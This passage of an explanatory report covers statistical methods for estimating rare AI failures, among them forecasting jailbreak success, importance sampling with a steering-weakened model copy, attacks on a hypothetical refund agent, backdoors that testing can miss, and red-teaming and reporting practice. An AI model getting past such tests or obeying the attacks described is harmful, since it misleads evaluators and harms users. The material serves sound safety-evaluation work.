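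Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, gives some support for the straight line. In this theory, the maxima of many kinds of random quantities approach one of three standard distributions, and the line follows from one of these, the Gumbel distribution. Whether language models behave this way has to be tested empirically.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using models from the Claude 3 and 3.5 families. When they used a sample of 900 prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. Across all sample sizes, 72% were. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so the other 28% must have been off by more than a factor of 1,000 on average.

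The direction of the errors also matters, because an underestimate falsely reassures the developer. The method underestimated the highest probability in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a standard curve to all the prompts instead of only the top ten.

Measuring the probability of one exact sentence misses other ways of giving the same dangerous information. So in a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled whole answers and checked them for key terms. The method predicted 75% of the cases where a prompt in the larger set worked more than half the time but none in the test set did.

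These forecasts covered at most a thousandfold increase in the number of prompts. Going from 1,000 test prompts to one day of ChatGPT messages is an increase of more than a millionfold, and the line might bend over that range. Butler and Finelli's warning about extrapolation also applies here, because a backdoor with a secret trigger, for example, might produce no near misses on ordinary prompts. Jones and colleagues drew the test prompts and the later prompts from the same source, so they did not study what happens when users or attackers change their behaviour.

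### Sampling from an unsafe copy

For a broad behaviour such as "any harmful answer", the tester cannot calculate the probability by multiplying the token probabilities of one sentence. Ordinary sampling works but is slow. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* shows how much a few samples can miss. When Llama 3.1 8B always chose its most likely next token, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each request, the model gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests.

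To reduce the number of samples, the researchers used importance sampling. They made an unsafe copy of the model by using activation steering to weaken its tendency to refuse, and sampled answers from the copy. They then corrected for the fact that the copy gives harmful answers too often. If p(x) is the original model's probability of writing answer x, q(x) is the copy's, and h(x) is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise, the estimate from k samples is

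(1/k) Σ h(xᵢ) × p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)

Suppose half of the copy's answers are harmful, and the original model is 5,000 times less likely to write each of them. The estimated rate of harmful answers from the original model is then 0.5 / 5,000, or one in 10,000. If the tester had drawn 500 answers from the original model, the tester would have had a 95% chance of seeing nothing harmful.

The steered copy only generates candidate answers. The calculation uses the original model's probability of writing them, so it does not matter here that no prompt can put the original model into the steered state.

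The copy must not be too different from the original, or a few answers with huge weights will dominate the estimate. The researchers therefore adjusted the strength of the steering, mixed the two models' token probabilities, and let the original model take over partway through an answer. Importance sampling matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of about one in 10,000.

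The check on the rarest cases is weak because the reference figures came from only 10,000 ordinary samples per prompt. If the true probability of a harmful answer is one in 10,000, a sample of that size will contain none 37% of the time. The researchers also left prompts with no harmful reference answers out of their main comparison. Some of their estimates are as low as five in a trillion, which is far too low for 10,000 samples to confirm. The method also requires the model's weights and a judge that can identify harmful answers.

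An accurate estimate for one prompt may not hold for a slightly different one. The researchers had another model rewrite each request in 25 ways without trying to make the requests more effective. The estimated chance that Phi-4, a small model from Microsoft, would give a harmful answer was five in a trillion for a question about making someone feel inferior because of their gender, but 1.5 in 1,000 for a version that asked about belittling someone.

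Importance sampling can also fail without visible warning. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) explain that the unsafe copy has to produce every important kind of failure. Suppose the email agent grants an undeserved refund once in 100,000 answers because it believes a false story, and nine times in 100,000 because it misreads the order date. If the unsafe copy almost never misreads dates, the estimate will usually be one in 100,000, a tenth of the true rate. Repeating the test with the same copy will probably give the same wrong answer.

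Yang and colleagues instead trained the copy's weights to make the event more common, while penalising changes that would make the estimate unstable. They tested this on more than 300 events with known probabilities, some as low as one in a billion. For GPT-2 and events rarer than one in ten million, 95% of estimates were within a factor of about 16 of the true probability, on average. Once the copy was trained, each estimate took only 128 samples. But to know the true probabilities, they had to use artificial events, such as whether certain tokens appear in the output. The larger of their two models also had only 2.6 billion parameters.

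Other methods can return an estimate of exactly zero when they fail to find the event. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) point out that some standard ways of scoring estimators cannot handle such zeros. They also found that the best method depends on which errors are worse. An estimator that tends to overestimate can be the better choice for catastrophic risks, but it causes more false alarms.

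Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, prove a lower limit on the chance that a model produces harm, as judged by their classifier. They add up the probabilities of the harmful answers that their search finds, much as Transluce does for its propensity bound. A high limit can prove that a model is too dangerous to release, but a low one does not prove that the model is safe. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) describes the field as still at an early stage.

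### Samples from the wrong inputs

None of these formulas can correct for a sample drawn from the wrong set of inputs. Suppose the shop tests a million English emails and finds no undeserved refunds, but the agent grants a refund to everyone who writes in Finnish. If 1% of real emails are in Finnish, the failure rate is at least 1%, more than 3,000 times the upper bound from the test. Kaur makes the general point that if failures occur only on inputs that are very rare in the test but make up nearly all real use, a clean test of any size is compatible with a failure rate close to 100%.

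The shop can allow for this if it knows roughly what share of its emails the sample does not represent. Call that share ε. Assuming the worst about those emails, the upper bound becomes

(1 − ε) × 3/n + ε

With ε at 1%, a clean test of 1,000 emails gives a bound of 1.3%, and a clean test of a million lowers it only to 1.0%. Halving ε lowers the bound for 1,000 emails to 0.8%. So after a fairly small number of tests, the shop gains more by making the sample more representative than by making it larger. But ε is a guess about which inputs are reachable, and a fraudster may send only emails of the kind the sample left out.

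More sophisticated estimates have the same limitation. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* reports that the estimated probability of extreme behaviour varied substantially with how the researchers generated their prompts. They present the figures as a way to compare models under the same conditions.

Kaur compared two widely used benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real messages to chatbots. The benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real messages, by two measures. A clean result on these benchmarks is therefore weak evidence about ordinary use. It might be better evidence about deliberate attacks, which the benchmarks imitate, but checking that would require a large public collection of real attacks, and Kaur knows of none.

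## Dividing a testing budget between likely, hostile and supposedly impossible inputs

Money spent on a more representative sample cannot also be spent on attacks or on checking which inputs can reach the system. Testers cannot avoid this tradeoff by picking the best of the four methods, because each is used to answer a different question.

| Method | Question answered | Main cost | Blind spot | Typical false reassurance |
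|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reachability analysis | Can this input, state or output ever occur? | Experts to define the region and the property, and computing time that grows quickly with the size of the system | Anything outside the stated region, entry points or model of the world | "We proved it safe", when the proof covers a tiny region |
| Fuzzing | Does anything break on inputs nobody thought to write down? | Building and maintaining harnesses, and sorting out false alarms | Faults that no check detects, and inputs the fuzzer hardly ever generates | "It ran for a month without a crash", when the harness never reached the code |
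| Adversarial search | Can somebody who is trying to cause a failure succeed? | Queries, skilled attackers and people to read the transcripts | Tricks outside the allowed inputs, and how often failures occur in use | "The red team found nothing", when it had two days and one technique |
| Testing with realistic use | How often will the system fail in ordinary use? | Access to private conversations, simulated tools and grading | New attacks, new features and failures too rare for the sample | "It fails once in a million conversations", when no attacker was in the sample |

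### Testing by expected use or hunting for bugs

Software engineers have studied a simpler version of this choice. *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability* (Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues, 1998) compares two ways of using a fixed number of tests. In operational testing, the tester samples inputs in proportion to how often they will occur in use and fixes whatever fails. In debug testing, the tester picks inputs that seem likely to fail. The measure was how often the program would fail in use after the fixes, rather than how many bugs the tester found.

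Suppose a program has one fault, which a fraction q of real inputs trigger, and a single bug-hunting test has a chance d of triggering it. After T tests, the expected probability of failure in use is

operational testing: q(1 − q)ᵀ

bug hunting: q(1 − d)ᵀ

Bug hunting is therefore better if d is greater than q. If the two kinds of test differ in cost, and the budget buys either T₁ bug-hunting tests or T₂ operational ones, bug hunting is better when d × T₁ is greater than q × T₂, as long as q and d are small. If an expert's hostile email costs as much as 50 replayed ones, it has to be more than 50 times as likely as a replayed one to trigger the fault.

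When there are several faults, it matters which ones the tester finds. Suppose the shop's email agent mishandles every email about an order split into two parcels, and these emails make up 1% of its mail. It also has 50 obscure faults, each triggered by one email in a million. The shop can run 100 tests, and each bug-hunting test has a 1% chance of triggering any given obscure fault.

| Test plan | Chance that one test triggers the parcel fault | Faults found, on average | Failure rate after fixes |
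|---|---|---|---|
| No tests | – | 0 | 1.005% |
| Operational testing | 1% | 0.6 | 0.37% |
| Bug hunting, badly aimed | 0.1% | 32 | 0.91% |
| Bug hunting, well aimed | 5% | 33 | 0.008% |

The badly aimed hunt finds about 50 times as many faults as operational testing but leaves the agent more than twice as likely to fail as operational testing does, which Frankl and colleagues call the "debugger's nightmare". The well-aimed hunt is far better than either, so the result depends on whether the testers' intuition leads them to the faults that matter in use.

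Software can have many faults that rarely cause failures. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, cites a study of nine large IBM products in which about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure about once in 5,000 years of use. Removing 100 such faults prevents one failure every 50 years, while removing one fault that causes a failure every five years prevents ten times as many.

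The better method can also change during testing. In one example from Frankl and colleagues, a program has one larger fault that affects one use in 1,000 and 19 smaller ones that each affect one in 10,000. Bug hunting is good at finding the larger fault and very bad at finding the others. After 400 tests, it is slightly ahead, with 2.26 expected failures per 1,000 uses against 2.50 for operational testing. The two methods are equal at about 1,318 tests. After 10,000 tests, the rate is down to 0.7 with operational testing but has leveled off at 1.9 with bug hunting. A tester would do best to start with bug hunting and then switch to operational testing, but cannot know when to switch without knowing which faults remain.

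This helps explain why later papers seem to disagree. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) notes that operational testing may beat directed testing even at finding bugs, while *Detecting Operational Adversarial Examples for Reliable Deep Learning* (2021) calls operational testing inefficient for that purpose. Either can be true, depending on how well testers doing directed testing choose inputs that expose bugs. The second paper proposes a compromise that uses gradients to search for failures but favours inputs likely to occur in use.

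Frankl and colleagues made the simplifying assumptions that testers notice every failure, that each fix removes the whole fault without causing new ones, that faults do not overlap, and that all failures are equally bad. Most of these assumptions fail for language models. Training the email agent to refuse one fraudulent story may leave a reworded version effective, or make the agent refuse honest customers. A grader may also miss the failure entirely.

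Another problem is that the calculation treats q as fixed, but an attacker who finds an obscure fault can trigger it every day. The case against hunting rare faults therefore applies to faults triggered only by accident, not to those somebody can exploit.

It also weakens when a program already fails very rarely. Operational testing will then find almost nothing to fix, so any further improvement would have to come from bug hunting. But bug hunting cannot show how reliable the program has become, and showing that may take more operational tests than testers can run.

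### A toy calculation of expected harm

A stolen payment is worse than a wrong delivery date, so a developer dividing a budget also needs a measure of harm. The expected harm from a group of inputs is the number that will arrive, times the share that cause a failure, times the harm of each failure. For inputs the developer believes are unreachable, the developer must also multiply by the chance that this belief is wrong.

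The numbers below are imaginary. One unit of harm might be an answer that wastes an hour of somebody's time.

| Inputs | Chance that they can arrive | Number that arrive if they can | Failure rate | Harm per failure | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary use | 100% | 1,000,000,000 | 1 in a million | 1 | 1,000 |
| Attacks | 100% | 10,000 | 1 in 100 | 100 | 10,000 |
| Thought unreachable | 1% | 1,000 | 1 in 10 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

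The developer expects only one in 100,000 inputs to be an attack, but attacks account for ten times as much expected harm as ordinary use. The supposedly unreachable inputs matter as much as a billion ordinary conversations, even though the developer is 99% sure that none will arrive.

The third total depends heavily on that 1%. If the chance of being wrong is 0.01%, the expected harm is

0.0001 × 1,000 × 0.1 × 1,000 = 10

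and the developer can reasonably ignore these inputs for now. Unfortunately, people are bad at distinguishing a 1% chance from a 0.01% chance, and a track record rarely helps. By the rule of three, a developer would need about 30,000 similar beliefs, all of them correct, to be confident that fewer than one in 10,000 is wrong. A figure that low has to come from something stronger than experience, such as a missing network cable or a proof about the software, and even these can fail if somebody changes the set-up.

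The average also does not show how the harm is distributed. Ordinary use will produce close to 1,000 units of harm every time. The supposedly unreachable inputs will most likely produce none, but there is a 1% chance that they produce about 100,000. A developer who could not survive a loss of that size should give the third row more weight than its average alone would justify.

### Where the next day of work does most good

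It would be a mistake to give most of the budget to attacks just because they have the largest total. What matters is how much harm the next day of work removes. Suppose the developer has four options, again with imaginary numbers:

| Option | Days of work | Harm removed | Harm removed per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a second barrier that cuts the chance of the "unreachable" inputs arriving from 1% to 0.1% | 2 | 900 | 450 |
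| Replay ordinary conversations and fix half of the failures | 10 | 500 | 50 |
| Search for attacks and fix a fifth of the weaknesses | 100 | 2,000 | 20 |
| Train the model to halve its failure rate on the "unreachable" inputs | 50 | 500 | 10 |

In 112 days, the developer has time for the first three options, which together remove 3,400 units of harm. Spending all 112 days on attacks would remove about 2,240 units if the daily rate stayed the same, but probably fewer, because later weaknesses usually take longer to find.

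The developer should recalculate after each step. Once the second barrier is in place, the expected harm from the supposedly unreachable inputs is only 100 units. Training the model on them would then remove 50 units in 50 days, or one per day.

The order also depends on guesses, but they don't have to be exact. The barrier removes more harm per day than replaying conversations as long as the original chance of being wrong is above about 0.11%, so the developer only has to judge whether the chance is above or below that figure. If the chance is 0.01%, the barrier removes only 4.5 units a day and falls behind the search for attacks.

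Guesses about ordinary use can be just as important. *Robust Dynamic Selection of Tested Modules in Software Testing for Maximizing Delivered Reliability* (2013) gives an example in which planning tests around a wrong estimate of how people will use a program makes the program much less reliable. Planning for a range of possible uses gives satisfactory results across that range. *Collective Risk Minimization via a Bayesian Model for Statistical Software Testing* (2020) suggests extra tests for the kinds of use where a change would raise the risk most. For the shop, that might mean testing more Portuguese emails than it currently receives if one mention on a Brazilian website could bring in hundreds.

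A test reduces harm only if somebody acts on the result, so the days in the table have to include time for repairs. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, says that red teaming measures security but does not improve it. If the shop has already decided to release the new agent whatever the tests find, and has nobody free to fix it, further testing wastes money.

### When blocking is cheaper than testing

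The second barrier works well in this example because nobody has to find out how the model behaves. Blocking an input usually takes less work than testing it when few people need the input and a simple rule can detect it. Two of the shop's 20,000 monthly emails might contain an encrypted PDF. The shop could spend two weeks fuzzing the decryption code, or an hour writing an automatic reply that asks for an unencrypted copy.

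Blocking all emails in Finnish would be just as easy, but if 1% of customers write in Finnish, the shop would turn away 200 people a month. Testing the agent in Finnish would probably be cheaper.

Some blocks are also much harder to check than others. Engineers can test a rule about file types or payment sizes fairly thoroughly, because it depends on only one or two properties. A filter for hostile emails depends on what each email means, so its inputs vary as much as the agent's, and the shop would then have two systems to test. Even a simple block needs regular testing on the running software, since an update can switch it off.

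The shop can also limit what the agent can do, rather than which inputs reach it. If a limit on refunds reduced the harm of each successful attack from 100 to 10, the expected harm from attacks in the toy calculation would fall from 10,000 to 1,000, even if the agent were fooled just as often. Such a limit also works against tricks that nobody has thought of. Thieves might respond by asking for ten small refunds instead of one large one, so the shop would also need a limit on each customer's total refunds.

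CSET proposes a similar approach to red teaming. Developers could closely restrict what a model can do instead of listing everything it must not do, and testers could help establish where the limits should be. This suits the email agent, which needs only a handful of actions, but is less suitable for a general chatbot, whose users expect help with almost anything.

### Red teaming as "security theater"

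People outside a company usually learn about its testing from a published report, and may take "we red-teamed the model" to mean that the model is safe. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024), Feffer, Sinha and colleagues argue that presenting red teaming as the answer to every risk verges on "security theater", measures that make people feel safer without doing much to protect them. Their paper examines six publicly reported exercises, including those for GPT-4 and Claude 2, and surveys 104 research papers.

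Feffer and colleagues found no agreement on what red teaming is or what a report should contain. Specific examples of harmful behaviour were published for only three of the six exercises they reviewed, and the full cost was not disclosed for any of them. Some testers with limited time kept returning to the kinds of harm that were easiest to produce, so harder ones may have gone untested. Descriptions of the repairs were often too vague to show whether the repairs had worked. Feffer and colleagues warn that red teaming could become "an approval-stamping process", in which a company gets credit for doing it regardless of the results.

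All six exercises found problems, but none led to a decision not to release the model. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because developers can fix the problems instead. A company that abandoned a model after red teaming would also be less likely to publish a report on it, so such models might be missing from the sample. The exercises date from 2023 or earlier, and Feffer and colleagues acknowledge that companies may do more than they publish.

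They see some value in red teaming, since in every exercise it revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. Their criticism is convincing when applied to how people use the results, particularly when a company cites red teaming without saying what the red team was allowed to try. CSET similarly describes a red-team result as a snapshot of what can happen under specific conditions.

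Some reports make those conditions clear. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, gives results as the estimated cost to an attacker of reliably getting past a model's safeguards. For two of the four models, it reports finding no general method that cost less than about $14,000. Readers can see that the search had a limit and roughly which attackers it might have missed.

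### What standards and regulators ask for

The most detailed reporting standard so far is *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a checklist that McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) drew up in consultation with 23 experts. It covers a related kind of test, benchmarks that measure whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. Under the checklist, a report should give the threat model, the number of test items, the exact model version, the safeguards that were switched on, the uncertainty in the results, and the results that would have changed the developer's conclusion.

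A test with the filters on can miss a model's weaknesses. For the shop, however, a test without them would exaggerate the risk from ordinary customers. Either test can be useful, but readers need to know which one the developer ran.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) used the STREAM checklist to compare the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each report contained useful details that the others left out, which suggests that developers could disclose more than they do. Even complete results may not support a report's conclusion. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* points out that o3 matched or beat human experts on several biology tests, and that OpenAI did not explain why it still concluded that the model lacked dangerous abilities. STREAM would show that such an explanation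 is missing, but it covers only the reporting, not the quality of the tests.

Government guidance has a similar gap around red teaming. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) tells evaluators to state what their tests cover and exclude, but its own scope excludes red teaming. NIST, the US standards agency, says in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* that consistent practices for AI evaluations are "only beginning to emerge".

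The European Union goes further in its code of practice for developers of the most capable general-purpose models. Developers who sign the code must submit a safety report before release and update it as the risks change, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. Their tests must match both the abilities of people who might misuse the model and the developer's expected use of it, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025). A signatory therefore has to consider hostile as well as likely inputs. But the safety chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), covers providers of models, not providers of systems built on them, so it would not require the shop to report anything about its email agent.

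Developers also use models internally before release, often with different tools and fewer restrictions. IAPS's *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* describes rules in California, New York and the EU that also call for reports on this use. Testers may learn little about internal use from results for the public product, because the reachable inputs are different.

### What a report has to say about its inputs

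A reader can judge a test only by comparing the inputs it used with the inputs the system will receive. For the email agent, a useful report would contain at least the following:

| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| The system tested | Version 3 of the agent, with its refund tool and email filter switched on |
| Where the inputs came from | 20,000 emails drawn at random from June, and 5,000 hostile emails written by a search program |
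| What the testers could change | The text of customer emails, but not order records or tracking pages |
| What they left out as unreachable, and why | Forged replies from the agent, because only the shop's software writes that part of the conversation; engineers last checked this on 1 July |
| What they left out for other reasons | Emails in languages other than English, for lack of money |
| Effort | 12 days of staff time and $900 of computing |
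| How they recognised a failure | A program flagged refunds, and two people checked each one |
| Results for each kind of input | No undeserved refunds from the June emails, and three from the hostile ones |
| When the results expire | When the agent gets a new tool, new instructions or a new model |

The two rows about omissions are the easiest to neglect. "We found no failures in Finnish" could mean that the testers tried Finnish and it worked, that they expected no Finnish emails, or that they ran out of money, and a reader would react differently to each. Feffer and colleagues recommend that reports name any significant risk the testers knowingly did not examine.

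Results for different kinds of input also need to stay separate. In the example, the agent passed 24,997 of 25,000 tests, or 99.99%, but that percentage doesn't show how well it handles either ordinary customers or thieves. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) has separate sections for challenging prompts, jailbreaks and instructions planted in outside material, which makes it less likely that readers will combine the results in this way.

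Even within ordinary use, an overall score depends on the mix of tasks. Zhao cites an evaluation in which GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one reading test and 55.2% on another. A simple weighted average would be 87% for a user with nine out of ten tasks resembling the first test, but 59% if nine out of ten resembled the second. Zhao therefore wants developers to make claims about particular users, and gives the example of a support service that handles billing disputes. The developer would release a version only if, for a stated group of customers, the 95% upper bound on the chance of a serious failure in one conversation was below 2.5%. Unlike "passed safety testing", this claim is specific enough to be proved wrong.

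A detailed report might also help attackers, who would learn that nobody had tested the agent with altered tracking pages. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that developers remove sensitive details from the public version, show them to an independent body such as a government AI institute, and publish a statement from that body. The public then has to trust that body's judgement, but doesn't have to rely only on the company that wants to release the model.
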